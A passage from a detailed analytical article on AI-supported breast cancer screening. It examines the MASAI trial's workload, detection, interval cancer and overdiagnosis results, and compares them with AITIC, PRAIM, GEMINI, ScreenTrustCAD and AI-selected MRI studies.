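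| 9.8 and above, the top 1% | extra high | two, with instructions to recall unless the finding was obviously false | yes |

The radiologists saw the score from the start but switched on the marks only at the end of their reading, much as the instructions for ImageChecker had required. Lång's team showed them the scores in the hope that they would dismiss more harmless findings in low-scoring examinations, where cancer is rare, and search harder in high-scoring ones. Only 7.2% of examinations scored 10, so the plan called for a single radiologist in about 92% of cases. The software failed to score 0.7%, which went to ordinary double reading.

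The primary outcome was the interval cancer rate. The team wanted to show that removing one reader from most examinations was safe, so the trial had to rule out an increase in interval cancers of 20% or more (the non-inferiority margin). They calculated that this would take 100,000 women. At the control group's actual rate, a 20% increase would mean one more interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of the three analyses included overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer as outcomes.

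### Less reading and more cancers

The interim analysis covered the first 80,033 women. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 in the control group. The difference in detection rates just missed statistical significance, but it was enough to show that detection had not dropped. The next table gives the results for the whole trial. Its figures for interval cancers, sensitivity and specificity come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) and from Lund University.

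| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Arbitration meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False positives | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
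| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 44% reduction is in readings, not hours, so it excludes any extra time radiologists spent looking at scores and marks. The saving is still large, and arbitration did not cancel it out.

The false positive rates of 1.5% and 1.4% were 1.455% and 1.447% before rounding, a difference of seven women. AI-supported reading therefore found 76 more cancers with seven more false positives, whereas Fenton's team had estimated 156 false recalls for each additional cancer found with computer-aided detection. Some of the credit belongs to the radiologists, who recalled only 39% of the women in the extra-high group despite instructions to recall nearly all of them. Swedish radiologists also generally recall few women, at about half the Norwegian rate, and readers who recall more readily might dismiss fewer of the software's false alarms.

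Detection increased by 29% (confidence interval 9% to 51%), more than in the interim analysis. Judging by the interim rates, the AI group had found about 40 more cancers than the control group after the first 80,000 women, and the last 26,000 women added roughly 35 to that difference. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had learned to work with the software and had come to trust it. But detection in the control group seems to have dropped at the same time, from 5.1 to about 4.5 per 1,000. Practice with the software cannot explain that drop, unless it made the radiologists less careful when they read without it. The drop is only about eight cancers, so chance is the simpler explanation, and chance probably also accounts for some of the late increase in the AI group.

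### What kind of cancers the software added

The early criticism of MASAI was about DCIS. In the interim analysis, about half of the additional cancers were in situ, and almost all in situ cancers are DCIS. In a commentary summarised by Springer Medicine, the Italian screening specialists Nereo Segnan and Antonio Ponti called the findings "of great interest" but asked whether the additional in situ cancers were harmless. The Lown Institute's *How AI-powered cancer screening could impact overuse* raised the same concern more sharply, noting that AI-supported screening had found nearly twice as much DCIS and warning of overtreatment.

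The full results answer part of this criticism. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, so in situ cancers rose by half rather than doubling. Almost all of the later increase was in invasive cancers.

| Cancers found at screening | AI-supported reading | Double reading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In situ, all** | 68 | 45 | +23 |
| DCIS, low grade | 3 | 3 | 0 |
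| DCIS, intermediate grade | 29 | 20 | +9 |
| DCIS, high grade | 32 | 20 | +12 |
| **Invasive, all** | 270 | 217 | +53 |
| Grade I (slowest-growing) | 100 | 67 | +33 |
| Grade II | 128 | 118 | +10 |
| Grade III | 35 | 29 | +6 |
| Up to 10 mm | 102 | 89 | +13 |
| 11–20 mm | 124 | 79 | +45 |
| Over 20 mm | 44 | 48 | −4 |
| No cancer in the lymph nodes | 206 | 160 | +46 |
| Cancer in the lymph nodes | 60 | 55 | +5 |

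(The pathologists could not grade or measure every tumour, and a few in situ cancers were not DCIS.)

Hernström and colleagues interpret these figures as early detection of clinically important cancers. Low-grade DCIS, the type most likely to be harmless, did not increase. High-grade DCIS, which often becomes invasive, accounted for about half of the additional DCIS. They concede that the nine additional intermediate-grade cases could add to overdiagnosis, but consider the number small. They also stress that 21 of the additional invasive cancers belonged to the more aggressive subtypes. Pathologists sort invasive breast cancers into subtypes by their receptors and rate of cell division, and luminal A has the best outlook. Triple-negative cancers, which have a poor outlook, rose from six to 16.

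This defence is sound for DCIS, but it barely addresses invasive cancer, which can also be overdiagnosed. Grade I cancers increased the most of the three invasive grades, rising by half and accounting for 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers. By subtype, 29 of the 53 were luminal A. Both figures are in the paper's results, but its discussion of overdiagnosis covers only DCIS, and its summary leaves out the grade I cancers.

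The same problem affects a more confident reading by a panel of European specialists. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the panel points out that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, "suggesting a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis". But a harmless invasive tumour would also be small and confined to the breast. A better argument for the panel's view is that most of the additional invasive cancers measured 11 to 20 mm. They were not so small that only a machine could see them, and many were probably close to causing a lump.

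The software may be worse at detecting invasive lobular cancer, a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram. AI-supported reading found 31 of these cancers, while double reading found 40. The difference could easily be due to chance, but Hernström and colleagues note that a Spanish study of AI-supported reading showed the same tendency.

### Twelve per cent fewer interval cancers?

After two years, 82 women in the AI group had developed interval cancers, compared with 93 in the control group. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit had to be below 1.20, so the trial narrowly passed its test.

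The result rules out the increase that the team was worried about, but it does not establish a reduction, because the data fit anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about four times in ten. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing* (Hall, 2026) quotes Gommers and colleagues acknowledging that the study "was not powered to show superiority". By a standard calculation, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group, compared with MASAI's 53,000, to have a four-in-five chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

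The publicity left out much of this. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases" and 12% fewer interval cancers, without a margin of error. ScreenPoint put the 12% in the headline of its announcement, *MASAI RCT* (2026). Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* made the strongest claim, that this was the first time AI had been shown to improve the outcomes of breast cancer patients. The trial did not follow patients after diagnosis. Lång told the site that the interval cancer rate is a very good surrogate for deaths from breast cancer, a claim MASAI did not test.

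Gommers and colleagues also highlight the types of interval cancer. The AI group had fewer that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than 20 mm (38 against 48) or of an aggressive subtype (43 against 59). The numbers are encouraging, and the investigators properly present them as descriptive. Even a difference as large as the one in aggressive subtypes, the largest of the three, would arise by chance about one time in nine. The three comparisons also do not confirm one another, because a single large, aggressive, invasive tumour counts in all of them.

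The primary result, in summary, is that the software allowed radiologists to do 44% fewer readings without a large increase in interval cancers, and possibly with a decrease. That is already valuable to a programme that cannot find enough radiologists.

### Sixty-five more women with cancer

Sensitivity was higher in the AI group, at 80.5% against 73.8%, and this time the difference was statistically significant. Screening found 338 of the 420 cancers diagnosed in the AI group and 262 of the 355 in the control group.

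The two totals should be nearly the same, because the trial assigned women at random and about the same number in each group should have had cancer. Yet the AI group had 65 more diagnoses, or 7.9 per 1,000 women compared with 6.7 in the control group. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 had been about to cause symptoms, the number of interval cancers would have fallen from 93 to 17.

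The 65 additional diagnoses also account for more than half of the improvement in sensitivity. If the software had helped radiologists find 11 of the 93 interval cancers at screening and changed nothing else, they would have found 273 of 355 cancers, a sensitivity of 76.9%, or 3.1 percentage points better than double reading. The remaining 3.6 points come from the 65 additional cancers, and sensitivity would have risen just as much if all of them had been harmless.

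There are three possible explanations. The cancers may have been real threats that AI-supported reading found more than two years before they would have caused symptoms. They may have been overdiagnosed. Or the AI group may have included more women with cancer by chance. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in only about two of every hundred trials, so it is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but it does make the estimate imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 10 to 120.

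The next table splits the totals by type of cancer, with the AI group before the control group in each cell. The counts of invasive cancers are published. Subtracting invasive interval cancers from all interval cancers gives the number of in situ interval cancers, which agrees with the sensitivity for in situ cancer that Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* (90.7% with AI and 91.8% without).

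| | Found at screening | Interval cancers | All diagnoses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive, aggressive subtypes | 98 / 77 | 43 / 59 | 141 / 136 | +5 |
| Invasive, luminal A or unclassified | 172 / 140 | 32 / 30 | 204 / 170 | +34 |
| In situ | 68 / 45 | 7 / 4 | 75 / 49 | +26 |
| All | 338 / 262 | 82 / 93 | 420 / 355 | +65 |

The AI group had 21 more cancers of aggressive subtypes found at screening than the control group and 16 fewer found between screenings, so the totals were almost equal. This pattern would be expected if AI-supported reading found dangerous cancers earlier, and it is the trial's best evidence that women may have benefited. Fewer women in the AI group also had a tumour larger than 20 mm, found at screening or afterwards (82, compared with 96 in the control group). Both patterns could be due to chance.

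Radiologists using the software found 32 more luminal A cancers (counting a few that laboratories could not classify), but no fewer cancers of this type appeared between screenings. The same was true of in situ cancers. Slow-growing or non-invasive types therefore made up 60 of the 65 additional diagnoses. This fits two of the explanations equally well. Slow tumours take longer than two years to produce a lump, so finding them early would not reduce the number of interval cancers, but they are also the most likely never to cause symptoms.

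Detecting more DCIS may have had a benefit that the table doesn't show. If Duffy's relation of one fewer invasive interval cancer for every three cases of DCIS detected holds here, detecting the 21 additional cases would have prevented about seven invasive interval cancers. The AI group did have 14 fewer, but nobody can tell how much of that difference was due to detecting DCIS and how much to detecting invasive tumours earlier.

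It is very unlikely that all 65 were overdiagnosed. The women were fairly young, and in Ryser's model overdiagnosis is least common at younger ages. If the model's overall figure of 15% applied to the 76 additional cancers, about 12 women would have been overdiagnosed. The true number could well be higher, because cancers found only by AI-supported reading grow more slowly than average. My guess is that most of the 65 were diagnosed early and a substantial minority were diagnosed unnecessarily, but MASAI's published data cannot confirm this.

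### What the next screening round could show

The women's next examinations could help settle the matter, because cancers already removed in one group should still be present in the other. The meaning of the results would depend on how radiologists read those examinations. The table shows what should happen to the gap of 65 diagnoses in each case, counting all diagnoses since the start of the trial.

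| If the 65 were | Next round without AI for everyone | Next round with AI for everyone | Each group read as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found early | gap closes | gap closes | gap stays about the same |
| Overdiagnosed | gap stays | gap closes | gap grows |
| Due to chance | gap stays | gap stays | gap stays |

With ordinary double reading for everyone in later rounds, the control group's cancer count will catch up if the 65 cancers were early finds. The matching tumours in the control group will have grown, and radiologists will find them or the women will notice lumps, though the slowest tumours may take more than one round. If the 65 cancers were overdiagnosed, the matching tumours are harmless ones that radiologists overlooked the first time and will mostly keep overlooking.

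Giving everyone AI-supported reading is less informative. The software would find the control group's harmless tumours as well as its dangerous ones, so the gap in cancers found between the groups would close whether the AI group's extra cancers were harmless or dangerous. Screening the control groups at the end of the old mammography trials hid overdiagnosis in the same way.

If each group kept its original way of reading, early detection would bring diagnoses forward at each round without adding to the total number of cancers, while overdiagnosis would add harmless cancers every round. These additions would probably shrink, because a more sensitive way of reading finds a backlog of slow tumours when it is first used. The backlog is also a reason not to expect the 29% increase in detection to continue indefinitely.

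If the control group catches up, two explanations would still be possible, but the types of cancer found would help distinguish between them. If the control group's additional cancers include large tumours or cancer in the lymph nodes, then the AI group benefited from earlier diagnosis. If they are nearly all small, grade I tumours and DCIS, that benefit is doubtful.

Lång told Allegretto that the team plans to study the next screening round and the long-term incidence of advanced cancers. The next-round examinations were due by the end of 2024, but the team does not seem to have published the results by December 2026. No letters disputing the interval cancer analysis seem to have appeared either. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI in screening. Wherever they did so before the control women returned, the second round will be of the least informative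 kind.

Another of Lång's plans could avoid this problem. Her team is running the same software on the control group's original mammograms, which it did not score during the trial. This will identify women the software would have flagged but two radiologists passed as normal. These women are the closest match to those who received the 65 additional diagnoses. Early detection is the better explanation for those diagnoses if many of the matched women later developed symptoms or advanced cancers, and overdiagnosis is the better one if they stayed well without treatment. The team is also reviewing the interval cancers to see which ones were visible on the earlier images.

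### Using the results elsewhere

The investigators think their evidence is sufficient for adoption. Gommers and colleagues write that health services may consider AI-supported screening for clinical practice, and Lång calls the practical hurdle rather low because a clinic only has to connect the software to its existing systems. The American cardiologist Eric Topol goes further in *Why All Mammograms Should Incorporate A.I*, citing MASAI and other studies to argue that it is time to use AI on every mammogram.

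Other specialists are more careful about where the results apply. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, welcomed the trial in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), but noted that it tested one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists, and did not evaluate long-term outcomes. Wendie Berg, an American radiologist, wrote in Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the United States does not routinely use double reading. MASAI compared one or two radiologists using AI with two radiologists working without it. American clinics generally have no second reader whose work AI could reduce, and their radiologists recall several times as many women as Swedish radiologists do, so the saving in work and the seven additional false alarms would not necessarily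 carry over.

In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature published up to the end of 2025, before MASAI's interval cancer results came out. They rated the certainty of the trial's evidence as moderate, higher than for any study of the software's accuracy on its own.

Software is also updated faster than trials can evaluate it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares MASAI's version of Transpara with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. That should make triage safer, because fewer of those cancers would go to a single reader. But the newer version did not improve on interval cancers, giving the highest score to 44.5% of the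 women who later developed them, compared with 45.0% for the older version. An upgrade could therefore raise detection again without further reducing interval cancers.

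## Other trials and programmes that use AI to read mammograms

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. A trial in Córdoba, in southern Spain, tested leaving unread the mammograms that the AI rated least likely to show cancer. Elsewhere, hospitals and screening programmes have used AI as an extra reader, to replace the second reader, or to warn a radiologist who has just passed a mammogram as normal. Nearly all of these studies found more cancers with AI. The change in the number of women recalled ranged from about a fifth fewer to about a fifth more. Very few of the studies have counted interval cancers.

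### The Córdoba trial

AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce mammography DBT workload for radiologists* describes an early simulation in which Córdoba researchers tested AI triage on 15,987 stored examinations. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports the results of the trial that followed, AITIC, which included 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024. Two radiologists independently read each examination as usual, and the team applied an AI strategy to the same women in parallel. Under the AI strategy, Transpara 1.7, the software used in MASAI, scored every examination. Those with low scores counted as normal without human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help.

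The AI strategy needed 63.6% fewer readings, against 44% fewer in MASAI. The detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, an increase of 15.2% (confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%). The recall rate rose by 14.8% (9.0% to 20.6%) and failed the trial's non-inferiority test. (Allegretto (2026), in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reported that it had passed, but the trial's abstract is clear that it did not.)

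Recall rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, or seven more women per 1,000, while cancer detection rose by one per 1,000. Six of every seven extra recalls were therefore false alarms. Over the whole trial, that comes to about 220 more recalls and 30 more cancers detected.

The value of finding those 30 cancers depends on their type and grade. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) reports that the AI strategy found 10.1% more invasive cancers and 35% more in situ cancers, and a higher proportion of grade I tumours. Given the overall rise of 15.2%, nearly half of the additional cancers must have been in situ. If only invasive cancers count as a gain, the number of recalls per additional cancer doubles to about 14.

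ScreenPoint, which makes the software, also reports that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers, or one for every 2,800 women, while standard reading missed 54. The gap of 43 is larger than the detection rates imply, so the two counts may not be on the same basis. For ten of the 11, only one of the two radiologists in standard reading had noticed the cancer, which suggests that they were hard to see. The balance clearly favours the AI strategy, but a woman whose visible cancer went undetected because nobody looked at her mammogram may disagree. ScreenPoint states that neither its American clearance nor its European certificate covers use without a human reader.

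The trial's three primary outcomes were workload, detection and recall, so the only harm they cover is false alarms. Its paired design is efficient, because every cancer that only one strategy found is one the other would have missed. But no group of women was screened with the AI strategy alone, so no length of follow-up can show whether that strategy leads to fewer interval cancers, or more diagnoses in total, than ordinary screening. Without a comparison of total diagnoses, a paired trial cannot measure overdiagnosis.

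### Why only ordinary mammography changed

In Córdoba, 17,333 women had ordinary digital mammograms and 13,968 had tomosynthesis, which produces a layered X-ray image. AI reduced the workload by a similar amount for both (62.1% and 65.5%). With ordinary mammograms, cancer detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recall by 13 per 1,000, or about eight extra recalls for each extra cancer detected. Both rates stayed about the same with tomosynthesis.

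The most likely explanation is the type of image. An ordinary mammogram flattens the whole breast into one picture, so tissue at different depths overlaps, which can hide a tumour or look like one. A radiologist who can view the breast in layers can often see the hidden tumour unaided, so the software adds less. If the software marks a harmless overlap, the radiologist can check the layers and dismiss it. Together, these two effects would leave detection and recall unchanged.

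The trial did not test this explanation. The software may also be worse at reading tomosynthesis, and Elías-Cabot's team called for more research on that. Or chance may have hidden a small effect, since 14,000 women would have had only about 90 cancers.

For a clinic that uses tomosynthesis, the trial suggests that AI triage mainly saves work. A retrospective Norwegian study suggests the same. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Chae, 2026) reports that among 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations, triage could have removed about 70% of the human readings while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

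### Germany, where radiologists chose when to use AI

PRAIM is the largest study of AI in routine screening. It covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software came from Vara, a Berlin company that employed some of the authors. The software tagged the least suspicious 57% of examinations as normal in the radiologists' worklist. If a radiologist passed one of the most suspicious 1.5% as normal, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious area and prompted a second look.

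An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists chose to open it in Vara's viewer; nobody assigned the women to groups. The radiologists could see which examinations the AI had tagged as normal before choosing a viewer. Some used Vara's viewer to read the tagged examinations quickly, then switched to their old viewer for the difficult ones, partly because Vara's viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together. This left the control group with a disproportionately large share of the cancers.

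*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* corrects for this by weighting, which makes a large difference. It gives the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given who read them and whether the software had tagged them normal.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group, raw | Control group, raw | AI group, weighted | Control group, weighted |
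|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Biopsies | 10.9 | 9.9 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Invasive | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| DCIS | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Detection in PRAIM was higher with AI before and after weighting, and the weighted increase was 17.6% (5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 16% higher in the AI group before weighting and 2.5% lower after it, so the often repeated result that PRAIM found more cancers without more recalls depends entirely on the weighting. The weighting was reasonable, and the team checked it in several ways, including a placebo analysis that correctly showed no effect. Ciurescu and colleagues rate the certainty of non-randomised studies like this one as very low, because radiologists who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't.

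The safety net gives more direct evidence because it shows what happened after each alert. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds about 1,077. They and their colleagues then recalled 541 of these women and found 204 cancers, or fewer than three recalls per cancer. Without the alerts, both radiologists, or at least the one using the software, would probably have missed these cancers.

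PRAIM measured more harms than most of these studies. Biopsies rose slightly, but a larger share of them found cancer (64.5% against 59.2%), so the number of women without cancer who had a biopsy stayed just under four per 1,000. The 67.6% increase in DCIS (29.6% to 116.8%) is more worrying. DCIS made up about 0.6 of the one additional cancer per 1,000. Only 61 of the 204 safety-net cancers were DCIS, too few to account for the whole increase. Either the software also changed how radiologists read the other examinations, or the weighting left some difference between the groups.

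Radiologists in the AI group also found fewer grade III cancers, the fastest-growing kind (0.6 per 1,000 against 0.8). The lower rate cannot be a benefit of earlier detection, because it was measured in the same round of screening. It may be due to chance, since the confidence interval barely excludes zero and the paper makes many such comparisons, but a programme would want to rule out the possibility that AI draws radiologists' attention away from these tumours. Data on interval cancers would help to settle this. The paper does not include them because its minimum follow-up was only 200 days, and the researchers planned to count them after two to three years. The paper nevertheless calls for "urgent efforts" to put AI into screening guidelines.

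### Denmark before and after AI

The Capital Region of Denmark, around Copenhagen, now uses AI in its routine screening. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) summarises the change as one more cancer found per 1,000 women, 20.5% fewer recalls and 33.5% less reading. If all of this is due to the AI, women there get more cancers found and fewer false alarms, so nobody has to decide how many false alarms one extra cancer found is worth.

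The two groups of women came for screening at different times, and radiologists, equipment, screening intervals and the women themselves may all have changed in between. Two studies from Córdoba show how much this can matter. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023) compared a year of AI-supported screening with screening without AI. Detection rose from 5.8 to 9.0 per 1,000, or by 54%, according to the counts in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026). The later paired trial used the same version of the software in the same programme and found an increase of 15%. The two studies used the software slightly differently, but most of the gap between their results probably comes from comparing different groups of women.

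The one-fifth fall in recalls is too large to dismiss, and its confidence interval is narrow (15% to 26%). Still, the Danish figures are better evidence that a programme can introduce AI without a surge in false alarms than that AI reduces them. According to Ciurescu and colleagues, researchers are still following up the effects on interval cancers, overdiagnosis and deaths.

### The software as an extra reader

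Adding AI software to the readings of two radiologists makes its contribution easy to see, because every additional recall and cancer detected is due to the software. De Vries and colleagues did this in GEMINI, a study of 10,889 women at the NHS screening service in Aberdeen in 2023. Some of the researchers worked for Kheiron, which made the software, Mia, but the team analysed the data in a secure workspace outside the company's control.

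Mia flagged 1,345 women whom the radiologists had not recalled. Other readers reviewed these examinations, usually for less than 30 seconds, and dismissed 96% of them, most often because earlier mammograms showed that the suspicious area had not changed. They recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, or one cancer for every five recalls. Seven of the cancers were invasive, all grade II or III, and three of the four cases of DCIS were high-grade. Cancers of these grades are less likely to be harmless than low-grade ones, although 11 is a small number.

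Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study in Germany, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, with 15,356 women and the version of Transpara used in MASAI. The software sent 861 more examinations to the consensus meeting, which led to 149 more recalls and the detection of ten more cancers. That is 15 extra recalls for each extra cancer detected, three times as many as in Aberdeen.

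The human readers account for most of this difference. In both places, about one flagged woman in 100 turned out to have cancer, but the German radiologists recalled one flagged woman in six and the Aberdeen readers recalled one in 24. In Germany, all nine of the invasive cancers that only the software had noticed were of the slow-growing luminal A type, while four of the 13 cancers that the software missed and a radiologist found were of the dangerous triple-negative type. Lehnen and colleagues rightly conclude that programmes should keep their human readers.

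Neither study reports interval cancers. The German study gives a sensitivity of 100% for two radiologists and the software together, but only because it counts just the cancers that at least one of the three detected. The GEMINI team plans to count interval cancers after three years, but all the women had the extra reading, so there will be no comparison group to show how many interval cancers the software prevented.

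GEMINI also simulated 16 other ways of using Mia. In the one the team had chosen in advance as the most important, Mia replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first that a woman need not be recalled, and then also acts as the extra reader. Detection would rise by 10.4%, recall would fall by 0.8%, and human readings would fall by up to 31%. The extra reading took place, but the replacement was only simulated, so the figures assume that first readers would be just as careful if they knew that software was often their only check. The figures also leave out the roughly one in ten women whose examinations Mia was not designed to read.

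### The software instead of the second reader

ScreenTrustCAD, a paired trial of 55,581 women in Stockholm, is the best live test of replacing one of two radiologists with software. According to Sossavi and colleagues' counts, one radiologist and the software found 261 cancers with 1,556 recalls, while two radiologists found 250 with 1,629. Replacing a radiologist halved the radiologists' readings and reduced consensus discussions by 21%. The result is modest but unusually clean, with slightly more cancers found and slightly fewer false alarms among the same women. Two radiologists and the software together found 0.3 more cancers per 1,000 women than two radiologists alone, with about five more recalls for each additional cancer.

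British studies of Google's system show that its effect on cancer detection depends heavily on arbitration, in which human readers settle disagreements. Kelly and colleagues ran the system on stored mammograms of 115,973 women from five NHS services. When it replaced one reader, detection before arbitration rose by 17.7% at services that arbitrate all recalls. Warren and colleagues then had readers arbitrate the cases from two services. The radiologist and the software together had flagged 17% more of the cancers than two radiologists before arbitration, but less than 3% more afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

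Arbitration also removed the software's false alarms. The final recall rate was 3.9% with the software and 4.2% without it. But the readers arbitrated 53% more cases, and at the service that arbitrates only disagreements the number more than doubled. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by 40% if one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings.

Both studies followed the women for 39 months and so include interval cancers, which is a strength. However, they cannot measure overdiagnosis, because nobody acted on the software's findings. If the software flagged a harmless tumour that was never diagnosed, the researchers had to count it as a false positive. In live use, the same flag could have led to a biopsy, a diagnosis and an operation, and the tumour would then have counted as a correctly detected cancer.

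Tests on stored images also do little to predict how the software will perform on new equipment. In London, as described earlier, Google's system at first flagged far more women than its target, and the team had to raise the operating point. Ciurescu and colleagues cite a worse case from another British programme, where the software would have recalled 48.3% of women at the manufacturer's threshold. Local adjustment reduced this to 13.0%, but the rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the X-ray machines.

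Google's system flagged far fewer women than radiologists did in one group, those attending for the first time. It flagged 7.1% of them, compared with 11.8% for the first reader, and found at least as many cancers. False alarms are most common at first visits, so these would be a useful place to try the system.

### How recall depends on the way a programme uses AI

The next table compares the live studies that give enough detail. The last column includes the recall that finds the additional cancer, so the number of false alarms is one lower than the figure shown.

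| Study | Role of the software | Extra cancers per 1,000 | Extra recalls per 1,000 | Extra recalls per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD | replaces one of two radiologists | 0.2 | −1.3 | none |
| PRAIM, weighted | tags normal examinations, warns about suspicious ones | 1.0 | −1.0 | none |
| MASAI | decides between one reader and two, marks images | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1 |
| GEMINI | extra reader | 1.0 | 5.1 | 5 |
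| ScreenTrustCAD | extra reader | 0.3 | 1.7 | 5 |
| AITIC | dismisses low-risk examinations, supports two readers for the rest | 1.0 | 7 | 7 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | extra reader | 0.7 | 9.7 | 15 |

All but the last of these figures compare well with the 12 false alarms per additional cancer when Dutch radiologists recalled more women, and all are far below the estimate of 156 for computer-aided detection. An extra reader can only add recalls, whereas recall fell slightly in the first two rows of the table. But the role of the software does not alone determine the number of false alarms per additional cancer, since AITIC and MASAI both used the same software for triage and their ratios differ sevenfold.

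Sossavi and colleagues looked for such patterns in 13 studies with about a million examinations. On average, AI changed neither detection (ratio 1.01) nor recall (1.00), but the average for recall means little because results varied so widely between studies. Recall fell by 11% with triage (confidence interval 4% to 18%). When AI replaced a reader, recall rose by 12% on average, but individual results ranged from a small fall to a 90% rise.

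The 90% rise came from a German simulation that recalled every woman flagged by either the radiologist or the software, with no consensus meeting to dismiss false alarms. The simulation found no additional cancers. In a simulation on 257,671 Danish examinations, replacing the second reader with Transpara caused 1,708 more recalls at one operating point and no change in recalls at a stricter one. The replacement reduced the number of cancers detected at both operating points, and by more at the stricter one.

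The 11% reduction with triage is the most quoted of these results and deserves the most caution. Four of the five triage studies behind it were simulations on old mammograms, and recall fell in all four. Recall rose slightly in the fifth, MASAI's interim analysis. The search for studies ended in January 2024, before AITIC and PRAIM reported.

Simulated triage reduces recalls almost automatically, because it removes any false alarms radiologists raised on the examinations the software dismisses and leaves their decisions about the other examinations unchanged. In PRAIM, radiologists in the AI group recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the software had tagged normal, and only 20 of them had cancer. The team calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, recall would have been 15% lower than without AI, with almost no loss of detection. AITIC put a very similar idea into practice,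 and recall rose by 15%. In a live trial, radiologists see the scores and marks on the remaining examinations and recall more of those women.

Simulations, by contrast, underestimate how many cancers the software detects, because they can count only cancers that were eventually diagnosed. This probably helps explain why Sossavi and colleagues found no gain in detection while nearly every live study found one.

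Ciurescu and colleagues pooled six later studies, most of them in live screening, and found recall ratios from 0.79 in an American tomosynthesis practice to 1.13 in Córdoba's first study. They conclude that the ratio depends on the threshold and on how disagreements are settled, rather than on the algorithm. That fits the contrast between Aberdeen and Germany, and it means a programme cannot predict its recall rate from someone else's trial.

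The most relevant evidence for countries where one radiologist reads each mammogram, such as the United States, is from South Korea. Ciurescu and colleagues report that in AI-STREAM, a prospective study in the national programme, radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 with the software's support and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in recall. Computer-aided detection failed when it was used this way, to support a single radiologist. AI-STREAM measured false alarms through recall, but it has not yet shown how the software affects interval cancers or overdiagnosis.

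### Using AI to choose women for MRI

AI can also help select women for MRI after a clear mammogram. MRI finds many cancers that mammography misses, but it is expensive and trained staff are scarce. Guidelines that recommend it usually select women by breast density. ScreenTrustMRI, a randomised trial by Fredrik Strand's group at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, instead used software called AISmartDensity. According to AuntMinnie, the software scores each clear mammogram on the woman's underlying risk, the chance that tissue is masking a tumour, and suspicious signs of cancer. The trial selected the 6.9% of women with the highest scores, according to Ciurescu and colleagues.

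*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) summarises the main results, which appeared on 30 November 2026. The team compared MRI with no MRI among 1,315 selected women, followed them for 27 months and counted "early detection failures", meaning interval cancers, invasive cancers larger than 15 mm and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. The rate was 26.1 failures per 1,000 women without MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it.

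These rates correspond to about 18 women in one group and three in the other. Chance would rarely produce such a gap, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Interval cancers alone fell by 19.4 per 1,000, so about 50 women needed an MRI to prevent one. In DENSE, the Dutch trial that selected women by density, the reduction was 4.1 per 1,000, or one for every 240 or so. (The DENSE figure given earlier, 2.5 per 1,000, is lower, probably because it includes women who were offered an MRI and declined.)

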